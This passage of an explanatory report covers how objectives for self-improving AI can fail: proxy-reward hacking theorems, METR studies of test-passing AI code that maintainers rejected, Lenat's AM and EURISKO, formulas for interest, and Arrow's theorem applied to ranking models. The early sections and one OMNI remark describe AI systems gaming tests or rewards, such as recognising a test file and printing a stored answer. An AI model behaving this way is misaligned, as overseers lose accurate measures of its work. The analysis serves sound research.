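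Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is safe, because the robot can increase its proxy reward only by cleaning at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and it can give up at most the kitchen in exchange.

This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A policy of always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1. If the robot instead tosses a coin, cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails, it gets a higher average score of 0.5, even though this policy is worth only 0.5.

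The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. It applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions and no unreachable states. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, roughly meaning that it includes some policy together with every policy whose probabilities are only slightly different. Then two reward functions are unhackable on the set of policies only if they rank all those policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. So no proxy on such a set can be useful, imperfect and completely safe at once.

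The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small shift in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Within an open set of policies, such a shift is always possible. For example, the robot's probability of cleaning the attic could rise slightly while its probability of cleaning the kitchen falls by twice as much. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because they also contain an open set.

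Skalse and colleagues proved that, for finite sets of policies, every reward function has at least one useful, imperfect and safe proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needed. The condition excludes sets where the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for simulators. An agent that plans inside an imperfect model of the world can rank two policies in the wrong order even with the correct reward, and on large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable. This is a problem for the 2009 suggestion that an AI could test its successor in a sealed-off environment before switching over, if that environment differs from the world where the successor will work.

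### From a possible hack to an actual one

These theorems show that a bad pair of policies exists, but a search might never find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition arguably too strict. Under this definition, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards that were never related to the purpose.

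*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a narrower guarantee, that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to a set of only two policies, the best one under the repaired proxy and a reference policy. This covers the comparison that matters when deciding whether to replace the reference policy with the optimised one.

Whether a search finds a hack depends partly on how many candidates it tries, so a timed test may be a good guide for years before it fails. Suppose one in a million candidate sorting programs recognises the company's test file and prints a stored answer. If the company tries a hundred candidates at random, its chance of finding such a program is about one in ten thousand. If it tries ten million, it will almost certainly find one, and that program will win because no program that really sorts the file can match its time.

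Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by Ibarz and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Pan and colleagues built deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. A proxy's good record under a weak search is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform under a stronger one.

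Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking the finished policy separately before using it. The Darwin Gödel Machine passed a check of this kind. The best agent from its SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its development, while the first agent scored 14.2 per cent. At least some of the improvement was therefore not specific to SWE-bench. But both benchmarks score code by running tests, so both would miss a flaw that the tests don't catch.

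### Code that passes its tests and gets rejected

A score can mislead people even when nothing has exploited it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which took the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the maintainers' tests, and passed all the tests on 38 per cent of its attempts.

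METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts and asked whether a maintainer could add the code to the project without further work. None was good enough, including the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the maintainers' tests had missed. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one.

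One task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The maintainers had written 26 test cases, covering empty texts, negative positions and emoji with different skin tones. A program can check all of those by comparing the output with the right answer, but it can't check this way whether the next programmer will understand the code.

This first study was small, and its judges did not work on the projects. METR (2026) therefore recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark from which people have removed unsuitable tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged, without being told which were which. They rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests, even after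 an adjustment for their own inconsistency.

METR adjusted the scores because the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, all of which their projects had already merged. It divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers as judges than with the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Part of the tests' apparent failure was therefore noise in the human judgements they were meant to match.

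The maintainers gave several reasons. Some changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the reported problem. More thorough tests could have caught many of these functional faults, but not the poor style.

Tests can also reject valid solutions, as the company's stopwatch does with sorting program C. OpenAI has pointed out that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because they were written to check one specific change and may fail other valid solutions. This seems to be rare in SWE-bench Verified, where people had already screened the tests. When METR had maintainers look at failed attempts at 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

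It isn't clear whether the gap between automated scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is growing. Across all five models, the acceptance rate rose by 9.6 fewer points a year than the automated score. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

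METR does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections.

A test can also include more of the maintainers' judgement. According to Hyrax (2026), the company Cognition did this in FrontierCode, a benchmark it released in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers of open-source software spent over 40 hours on each task writing criteria for an acceptable solution. The best model on the hardest group of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, met the criteria 13.4 per cent of the time. That figure is not comparable with METR's, because Cognition chose those tasks for their difficulty. But FrontierCode shows that experts can put a good deal of their judgement into a fixed test if they have a week to spend on each task.

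### Bad objectives and impossible ones

None of these failures proves that an adequate objective cannot exist. The theorem about hackable proxies assumes that one does, since its true reward ranks every policy correctly and a search could optimise it safely. The theorem doesn't address whether human purposes can be written as such a function.

The failures also don't show that a good standard has to keep changing. The maintainers who rejected working code may have wanted the same things for years, such as code that a stranger can read and that doesn't break anything else. Their standard was hard to automate because applying it takes knowledge of the project and of the people who will work on it. FrontierCode supplies some of that knowledge in advance for each task. Somebody has to supply it again for a new task, unless the evaluator already has it.

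## Can novelty and interest be written as a formula?

Instead of writing a new test for every task, a designer could write a single rule for what deserves attention and apply it everywhere. A search that followed such a rule would need no goal. It would work on whatever the rule rated most interesting, and the ratings would change as it learned. Researchers have proposed such rules since the 1970s, and some are simple enough to work through by hand.

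### Programs that rated their own ideas

In 1976 Douglas Lenat completed AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics without a particular theorem as its goal. It started with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics for inventing and examining new ones. Lenat (1979) explains in *AM article for AI Handbook* that AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. A heuristic that proposed a task had to attach reasons for doing it. AM combined these reasons into a number and always worked next on the task with the highest number.

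In one run, AM had just defined the divisors of a number. Following a heuristic to look at extreme cases, it searched for numbers with very few divisors. It found one number with a single divisor, 24 numbers with two and 11 numbers with three. All those with three were perfect squares, and their square roots all seemed to have exactly two divisors. AM calculated that this was unlikely to be a coincidence and raised the interest ratings of the concepts involved. The numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes, and the user then typed in that name.

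Within a couple of hours AM had defined about 300 concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. AM could not prove anything, and its heuristics became less useful as its concepts moved further from the ones it started with.

EURISKO, its successor, could therefore rate and alter heuristics too. It gave each concept a Worth between 0 and 1,000. Lenat applied EURISKO to a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The Worth of one weapon, the energy gun, fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that enough armour made it harmless. EURISKO's fleets won the American national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, while most opponents had about 20 much larger ones. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to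 the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

The fleets are weak evidence for a general formula for interest, because EURISKO could test them in simulated battles, which made the work close to ordinary search against a fixed test. In mathematics, which had no such test, EURISKO evaluated about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. Lenat reports that people who inspected them agreed. But EURISKO produced no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory.

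### Lenat's own contribution

Lenat was part of the evaluator throughout EURISKO's work on the fleet game. After about every 12 hours of running time, he went through what it had produced, removing heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarding ones that seemed good. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

The human contribution to AM is harder to pin down. The program reached numbers through a heuristic called CANONIZE, which replaced every element of a list with the symbol T. This made lists of equal length identical, so a list of three Ts could stand for the number three. Haase (1987) partly rebuilt both programs and reported in *Discovery Systems* that AM had used CANONIZE only once, because the heuristic could not work on the concepts it produced. In Haase's view, AM had found only a special kind of list, and Lenat supplied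 the rest by naming it "Numbers". AM then defined addition and multiplication on these lists by itself. But Lenat had written that it would be unfair to give AM a heuristic that could guide it in only one situation, and CANONIZE came close to that in practice.

Lenat also tested the ratings directly, by making AM alternate between its top task and a random one. AM took about twice as long, and its behaviour no longer looked rational to the person watching. Random tasks that achieved nothing would double the time, since half the steps still went to the top task. The ranking was therefore better than chance, but the test doesn't show how good a ranking AM needed.

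AM may not have needed a very good formula for interest. It represented concepts as short Lisp programs and made new ones by editing the code. Lenat concluded that this had worked because Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small edit to a useful mathematical concept often produces another. The same edits to heuristics almost always produced useless rules. Lenat and Brown therefore asked, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, where the meaning of the discovered concepts resides. If most of AM's candidates were reasonable before it rated them, whoever chose the language deserves some of the credit for its judgement.

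Outsiders had trouble settling such questions. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as an example of research that rests on an impressive system whose techniques remain obscure. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich considered AM a success in its behaviour but a failure in its method, because nobody had followed up to find out what caused its successes and failures. Lenat later said he had no surviving copies of AM or EURISKO. In November 2023, after his death, enthusiasts found the code for both in an archive of old Stanford files, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (2023). Somebody has since run EURISKO almost unchanged.

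That shows the program exists and works, but it doesn't reproduce the tournament fleets. Anyone trying to reproduce them would have to decide whether to include Lenat's morning reviews. Running EURISKO without the reviews and comparing the fleets would be the more informative experiment.

### Why rarity is not enough

Lenat wrote AM's heuristics for mathematics. A formula for every subject has to be simpler, and the obvious candidate scores an experience by its rarity, meaning how seldom the learner has met anything like it.

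Suppose you toss a coin 1,024 times and write down the results. There are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible records, so almost certainly nobody has ever seen yours, and the next one will be just as new. An agent rewarded for rarity could keep earning reward by tossing coins for ever. Treating similar records as the same prevents this, but somebody has to decide what counts as similar. Lehman and Stanley made such a decision for novelty search when they described each robot only by where it stopped.

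Rewarding an agent for failed predictions has the same fault, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) describe in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* as the noisy television problem. An agent rewarded for surprise will keep watching a screen of static because it can never predict the static, even though it can learn nothing from it.

### Interest as a fall in description length

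Jürgen Schmidhuber's answer, which he developed in papers from the early 1990s onwards, was to reward improvement instead of surprise. In the version known as compression progress, the learner keeps the shortest description it can find of everything it has observed. The length of the description in bits is

*L* = (bits to state the learner's model) + (bits to state the data with the model's help)

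and the interest of a new observation is how far *L* falls when the learner improves its model:

interest = *L* before learning − *L* after learning

A learner that recognises repetition but little else is given three sequences of 1,024 bits. The first is all zeros, and the second is a record of coin tosses. The third starts with 0 and repeatedly adds a copy of itself with every bit flipped, giving 01, then 0110, then 01101001, until it has doubled ten times. The lengths given below for the zeros and the doubling rule are only illustrative.

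| Sequence | Length before learning | Length after learning | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Reversed doubling | 1,024 | 100 | 924 |

The zeros and the coin tosses both score nothing, the zeros because the learner can already describe them briefly and the tosses because no brief description exists. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of tosses can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short descriptions. The doubling sequence has as many ones as zeros, so at first it is exactly as unpredictable to this learner as the tosses, and only trying to learn them reveals the difference.

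Counting the bits in the model matters because otherwise a learner could copy the coin tosses into its model, describe them with no further bits, and be credited with 1,024 bits of progress.

The scores depend on what the learner knows at the time. On a second viewing, the doubling sequence scores zero because the learner already knows the rule. The zeros would have scored high for a learner that had not yet grasped repetition. New data can also score well by shortening the description of old data. For a learner with years of tide tables, a table of the moon's positions may be valuable mainly because it helps explain the tides.

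### Novelty and learnability for an observer

Compression progress scores one observation at a time. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition of when a whole system is open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new and interesting things without a final goal. The system produces a sequence of artefacts *X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> and so on, which might be designs, proofs or game strategies. An observer who has seen the first *t* of them predicts a later one, *X*<sub>*T*</sub>. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how bad the prediction is, and E[ ] is its average over any randomness in the artefacts.

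The system is novel if, for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is some *T*′ > *T* such that

E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, something harder to predict is always still to come.

The system is learnable if, for every *T* and all *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Seeing more of the past always makes a given future artefact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable.

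Static on a television fails the novelty condition because, once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, later screens are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching to an unrelated random channel, the observer may keep finding novelty, but the system isn't learnable because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

Observers can reach different verdicts because the loss depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, an engineering student could learn from them and be surprised, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight would not find them new. One observer's verdict can also change over time. A person reading Wikipedia in a good order may find it open-ended until they run out of memory. After that, forgetting the articles on basic calculus would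 make later ones harder to follow.

The definition is stricter than ordinary usage, because a single uninformative artefact violates the learnability condition. No one can confirm by watching a system that its novelty will never end, so Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended up to a time limit. They put that limit at about a month for AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, because its novelty levels off after that much training.

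Hughes and colleagues leave interest to the observer's choice of loss, rather than giving it a term in their formulas. For them, the interesting features of an artefact are those the observer has decided are useful to learn about. Their definition is therefore compatible with any view of what is interesting, but it doesn't specify one.

### Asking a language model what is dull

A robot in a kitchen could spend forever learning to lay out the cutlery in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new, and the robot can get better at it. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, use this example to show that choosing tasks by learnability still leaves far too many. They argue that hand-written measures of interest keep failing in this way, and propose using a language model to judge what is interesting, since its training text includes so much writing about what people find interesting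 or boring.

The method first measures learning progress on each task, roughly the gap between the agent's recent success rate and a slower-moving average of it. If the agent now succeeds 30 per cent of the time, against a slower average of 20 per cent, it is making progress, so the method makes it practise that task more. The language model then reads a list of what the agent already does well and marks other tasks as interesting or boring. The method multiplies the practice weight of every boring task by 0.001. The agent therefore practises an interesting task a thousand times as often as a boring one with the same learning progress.

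One experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers took 15 tasks, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe, and added 90 dull variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time. These are the medians of ten runs:

| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and dull tasks learned (of 105) | Average success on interesting tasks |
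|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| By learning progress and the language model | 14 | 82 | 78% |

In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of instruction to follow, the agents learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks respectively.

The researchers decided in advance which Crafter tasks were dull, and most people would agree that collecting seven pieces of wood adds little to collecting six. The language model GPT-3 did almost as well as a filter that used the researchers' labels, but this shows only that it could recognise obvious repetition. The middle column is more impressive because it includes the dull tasks. Agents that mostly avoided practising the dull tasks still learned more of them, about 68 against 46, presumably because skills carried over from other tasks.

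Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the method works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. What helps a person learn may not help a machine with different abilities and knowledge, and a language model has no special access to what it is about to understand. They also question whether human writing can be used to tell promising directions from dead ends in a field that people have not explored. The Crafter results don't test this, because people designed the game and know it well.

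### Predicting progress before paying for it

Compression progress also has the practical defect that the learner finds out how interesting something was only after learning it, whereas someone choosing a research project needs to know beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore redefine interest as a forecast of future compression progress, and ask whether past progress helps predict it.

Let *K*<sup>*r*</sup>(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that prints the data *x* within *r* steps. As *r* grows, this length never rises, and now and then it drops because the extra computation has made a shorter description available. Each drop counts as a discovery. The theory measures how far the search has gone by the complexity in bits of the models it has covered. If the search has reached complexity *t*, and the last drop came at *m*, the difference *t* − *m* is the stagnation length.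 For data of length *n*, the probability of any further drop is

2<sup>−(*t* − *m*) + O(log *n*)</sup>

so each extra bit without a discovery roughly halves the chance of another. Ten bits reduce it about a thousandfold and twenty about a millionfold. The O(log *n*) term is a correction that grows slowly with the amount of data, but it can swamp the effect when the stagnation is short. How recently the last discovery came matters far more in this theory than how large it was or how many came before it.

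The result depends on an assumption about where data come from. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three such assumptions, or priors. Under the length prior, a monkey typing at random produces the data directly. Under the algorithmic prior, the monkey types a program that prints the data, which makes data with a simple cause more likely. The speed prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

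Suppose the best description so far is 101 bits longer than *t*. A further discovery is then about 100 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior. It would also save about 50 bits instead of 2, so the expected progress is about 2,500 times as great. Under the speed prior, the chance of another discovery is close to zero, because in a world that favours fast programs the learner would probably have found the patterns already. A learner with the same record of progress could therefore be justified in carrying on or giving up, depending on what kind of world it thinks it is in.

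The theorem also converts bits of complexity into running time with the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before stopping. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the researchers ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. The largest set had about 2.3 billion programs. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as the stagnation grew longer, though the results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than the theory.

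Very short programs may be a poor model of a research field. Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves suspect that subjects such as biology and the weather have regularities at many levels, so that a long history of discovery would be a better guide than the date of the last discovery. Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from watching research, where a field often seems to stagnate and then has a burst of discoveries. He gave EURISKO a separate task list for each topic so that it would stay on one topic for a while, arguing that a researcher who left whenever progress levelled off would make only superficial discoveries in many fields.

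A learner could settle such a disagreement case by case if it could recognise what kind of data it was looking at. Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat this as a choice of prior, because a learner that recognises a mathematical proof should expect deeper structure than one that recognises noisy measurements. But recognising them takes knowledge of mathematics and measurement, and the formula specifies how to use that knowledge without providing it.

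### One rule, changing verdicts

Compression progress, novelty search and OMNI's learning progress can all be written in the form

interest of *x* at time *t* = *F*(*x*, *M*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *M*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the learner knows, remembers or can do at time *t*. People choose *F* once. The learner then changes *M*<sub>*t*</sub> by learning, and the same sequence of bits can score 924 one day and zero the next. *F* is a fixed objective, even though no candidate has a fixed score.

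A change in what a system finds interesting therefore doesn't show that its standard has changed. The same may be true of a person who loses interest in noughts and crosses and takes up chess, if both choices come from a constant preference for games they can still learn from. Changing *F* itself would be a different achievement. Hughes and colleagues don't allow their observer to do this. Its loss must be fixed without any knowledge of the system, because otherwise the observer could ignore the artefacts, make up more rewarding ones and declare the system open-ended.

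A fixed *F* also remains open to reward hacking. OMNI counts a fall in success as well as a rise, so that the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting. This is sensible while the agent can't control what it forgets. A learner that could, and that was optimising for the score, could raise it by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same task.

More importantly, the formula leaves out whether the new thing is worth having. The sorting program C sorts a large file in pieces, which programmers have known how to do for decades. A learner trained on their textbooks would therefore get almost no compression progress from C, even if the company's customers badly needed it. A program that shuffled its output according to an intricate hidden rule might give the same learner a lot of progress and be useless to everyone.

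OMNI's prompt comes closer, because the researchers take "interesting" to mean roughly worthwhile as well as new. But the language model learned what counts as worthwhile from people's writing, and they instruct it to value learning as many different skills as possible, whereas a company choosing between sorting programs has other priorities.

When Lenat applied EURISKO to chip design, the criteria for an interesting device included some of what engineers want, such as less power, fewer components, higher speed and easier manufacture. A device that was better in any one of these ways was worth keeping, even if it was slightly worse in others. That rule is enough to build a collection of promising devices, but an engineer choosing one for a product still has to decide how much extra power a gain in speed is worth.

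## Can competing standards be combined into one ranking of better and worse?

Builders of self-improving software face trade-offs like the chip engineer's between speed and power. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that improvement is fairly easy to define for an algorithm with one job. A version that gives the same answers in less time is better. General-purpose software can gain in one domain while losing in another, which makes it hard to call the new version an improvement.

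Yampolskiy himself proposes to avoid this problem by giving the software IQ tests adapted for machines. Scores on these tests should correlate with the g-factor, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. If a program's abilities also rise and fall together, almost any mixture of tests will give the same result. But the objection concerns changes that raise some abilities and lower others, and whether such a change counts as an improvement depends on how many points the test gives to each ability.

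### Kuhn's five standards

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian Thomas Kuhn found the same difficulty in science. He named five standards that scientists share. A good theory is accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new findings. Kuhn thought these standards were essential to science but could not settle every choice between theories.

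One reason is that the standards are imprecise. Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the planets' motions, where Ptolemy had put the earth. To explain the broad pattern of those motions, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy two, so in that sense Copernicus's theory was simpler. But astronomers' work was to predict where a planet would be on a given night, and that took about as much calculation with either theory.

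The standards also conflict. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted explanations of falling stones and water pumps relied on a stationary earth. Even accuracy can favour different theories on different observations. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do. But the older theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists could disagree about which of these mattered more without violating any of the five standards.

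Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. A search that kept only more accurate theories would have discarded it before then. Kuhn remarks that Copernicus's work might have been forgotten if nobody had found other reasons to prefer it.

Kuhn concluded that two scientists with the same evidence and standards can choose different theories without either being irrational. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that the main obstacle is how to weigh the standards. Imprecision in a standard reduces to the same problem, because one can split "simplicity" into clear standards such as "few circles" and "little calculation", and then must decide how much each should count.

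### Arrow's theorem and the cycle

In Kuhn's view there were too many acceptable algorithms for choosing a theory, and no neutral way to pick one. Okasha considered the more worrying possibility that there are none. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a theorem about combining voters' preferences, and Okasha applied it to theories by treating each standard as a voter. Every standard ranks the theories from best to worst, with ties allowed, and a rule has to turn those rankings into a single overall ranking. Arrow's conditions then become:

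- The rule produces an overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are.
- If every standard ranks one theory above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how each standard orders those two, and not on where any third theory comes.
- No single standard decides the overall order of every pair that it separates.

Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all four conditions when there are three or more alternatives.

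Majority rule shows what can go wrong. Baumann (2005), in *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of ‘Is a Better Theory Than’*, uses this example:

| | Explanatory power | Support from data | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Theory A is better than theory B in explanatory power and simplicity, so it wins by two standards to one. B beats theory C in explanatory power and support from data, and C beats A in support from data and simplicity. Every theory loses to another, so counting standards this way gives no overall ranking.

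Such cycles need not be common. There are 216 ways for three standards to rank three theories without ties, and only 12 produce a cycle. But Arrow's first condition requires the rule to handle all 216.

Rules that avoid cycles break some other condition. Suppose each of five standards gives two points to the theory it ranks first, one to the second and none to the last. If three standards rank the theories A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, then B beats A by seven points to six. If those two standards change their rankings to B, A, C, then A beats B by eight points to seven, even though every standard still orders A and B as before.

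Okasha considers whether it helps that many scientific choices are between only two theories, since majority rule works well for two. The improvement loop described at the start of the report also compares just two versions at a time. But if the loop used majority rule on these three standards, it could replace A with C, C with B and B with A, returning to A even though each replacement counted as an improvement.

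A loop that ranks options by a single numerical score cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. But someone has to decide how to combine the standards into that score.

### Using more than the order

Making one standard decisive would avoid the impossibility. Someone who cares mostly about evidence could always prefer the theory that fits the data better and use simplicity only to break ties. But real data contain random errors, and a theory complicated enough to fit all of those errors will usually predict new data badly. Okasha therefore rejects this option even for people who care only about evidence.

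He prefers an approach that the economist Amartya Sen developed for social choices. Arrow's rule receives only rankings, so it cannot take into account that one theory is slightly simpler but far less accurate. Sen showed that the impossibility disappears if the rule also receives magnitudes that are at least partly comparable across standards. Measuring each standard more finely is not enough without such comparability.

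Statisticians already do this when they choose between models. The Akaike criterion scores a model as

score = log-likelihood − *k*

where the log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line has two parameters and a parabola three. Suppose the line's log-likelihood is −20 and the parabola's is −19.5. The scores are −22 and −22.5, so the line wins. If the parabola's log-likelihood were −17, its score would be −20 and it would win. In both cases the parabola fits better and the line is simpler, so a rule that received only the rankings could not tell the cases apart.

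Percentages sometimes make standards comparable enough to combine. Suppose a new sorting program takes 20 per cent less time than the old one but uses 10 per cent more memory. Those figures are the same whether the company measures time in seconds or minutes. It could multiply time by memory and prefer the program with the smaller product. This favours the new program, whose product is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 times that of the old one. But it could also multiply time by the cube of memory, which gives a ratio of about 1.06 and favours the old program. Both rules are consistent, and the percentages do not determine which is right. Okasha acknowledges that escaping Arrow's theorem in this way leads back to Kuhn's problem of too many algorithms.

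Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, replies that comparable magnitudes are rarely available. In the 1940s biologists disagreed about whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and neither theory had parameters to count. Fruitfulness probably allows only an ordering. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, sees little disagreement, since he had claimed only that the approach works in some cases. He adds that two standards can be partly comparable without sharing a scale, as the sorting percentages illustrate.

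Baumann argues that cycles can occur even when we know how much theories differ on each standard, because small differences may not matter until they add up. Suppose theory D explains one unit more than E, and E one unit more than F, and each is slightly more complex than the next, but not by enough to matter. D is then better than E, and E better than F. But D's extra complexity over F may outweigh two units of explanation, which makes F better than D. One could prevent this by giving each theory a single number for overall goodness. Baumann objects that this assumes a single quality of goodness in addition to the standards. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to describe how scientists compare theories, but someone designing an improvement loop has a reason to impose the single number, because it prevents cycles.

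### Grades, restrictions and refusing to rank

A judge who cannot measure a theory's simplicity may still be able to grade it "very good" or "fair". *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* suggests using such grades to avoid the impossibility. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, develops a version in which a theory's overall grade is the median of its grades, and the grades around the median break ties.

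He imagines these grades from an astronomer around 1600:

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very good |

Both medians are "good". Ptolemy wins the tie because his other two grades are closer together, which the method treats as greater agreement. If simplicity counts double, the middle two grades are "very good" and "good" for Copernicus and "good" and "fair" for Ptolemy, so Copernicus wins. Using grades therefore avoids the impossibility, but the ranking still depends on how the standards are weighted. The grades also need a common scale, on which "good" for accuracy means as much as "good" for simplicity.

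According to another group of replies, a rule may not need to handle every combination of rankings. Morreau (2013) observes in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* that new data can change which of two theories fits better, but not which is simpler. In his small model of science, with seven theories and two standards, Arrow's first condition would require the rule to handle more than 2.2 billion combinations, of which at most 511 could occur.

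Okasha (2015) accepted the criticism but pointed out that related impossibility theorems need far less variety than Arrow's. He also reported a partial result by the economist John Weymark for two standards that allow no ties, one of which has a fixed ranking. An acceptable rule exists in that case, but among any three theories, one standard alone decides the order of at least one pair. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* reports later work showing that Morreau's restriction is compatible with Arrow's other conditions.

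The restriction helps most when the theories are known in advance. Morreau proved that an impossibility returns if one rule must treat every set of theories alike and those sets differ enough from one another. A self-improving system might well face this impossibility if it applied a single ranking-based rule to whatever versions it produced.

The last option is to leave some pairs unranked, and to call one theory better than another only if it is at least as good on every standard and better on at least one. People with very different priorities can accept such a verdict. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* gives the example of Newton's physics, which it considers better than Cartesian physics on every standard. But the rule leaves Copernicus and Ptolemy unranked, as well as sorting program C, which handles larger files more slowly.

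How much that matters depends on what the ranking is for. Boyer-Kassem notes that a funding body can support two unranked theories and a university can teach both, but a scientist usually has to choose one to work on. Similarly, a system with an archive, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, could store both versions of a program, but it would still need a way to choose which one to give customers.

### The weights inside an average

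Developers often summarise an AI model by averaging its scores on several benchmarks. The average always produces a ranking, because it treats a point on one benchmark as worth a fixed number of points on another. With invented scores for two versions of a model, the choice of that number decides which is better:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70 | 82 |
| Medical questions | 80 | 70 |
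| Average, equal weights | 75 | 76 |
| Average, 40% coding and 60% medical | 76 | 74.8 |

The new version gains 12 points in coding and loses 10 in medicine, so it ranks higher only if coding has more than 10/22 of the weight, or about 45 per cent. A software company and a hospital could agree that these scores are correct and still reasonably prefer different versions.

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the benchmarks report their results. Suppose each medical question has four possible answers, so that guessing gets 25 per cent right. A developer might rescale the scores so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result still earns 100. The old version's 80 then becomes 73.3 and the new version's 70 becomes 60. With equal weights, the old version now leads by 71.7 to 71, although neither model's answers have changed. Adding a second coding benchmark with similar results would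 put the new version ahead again.

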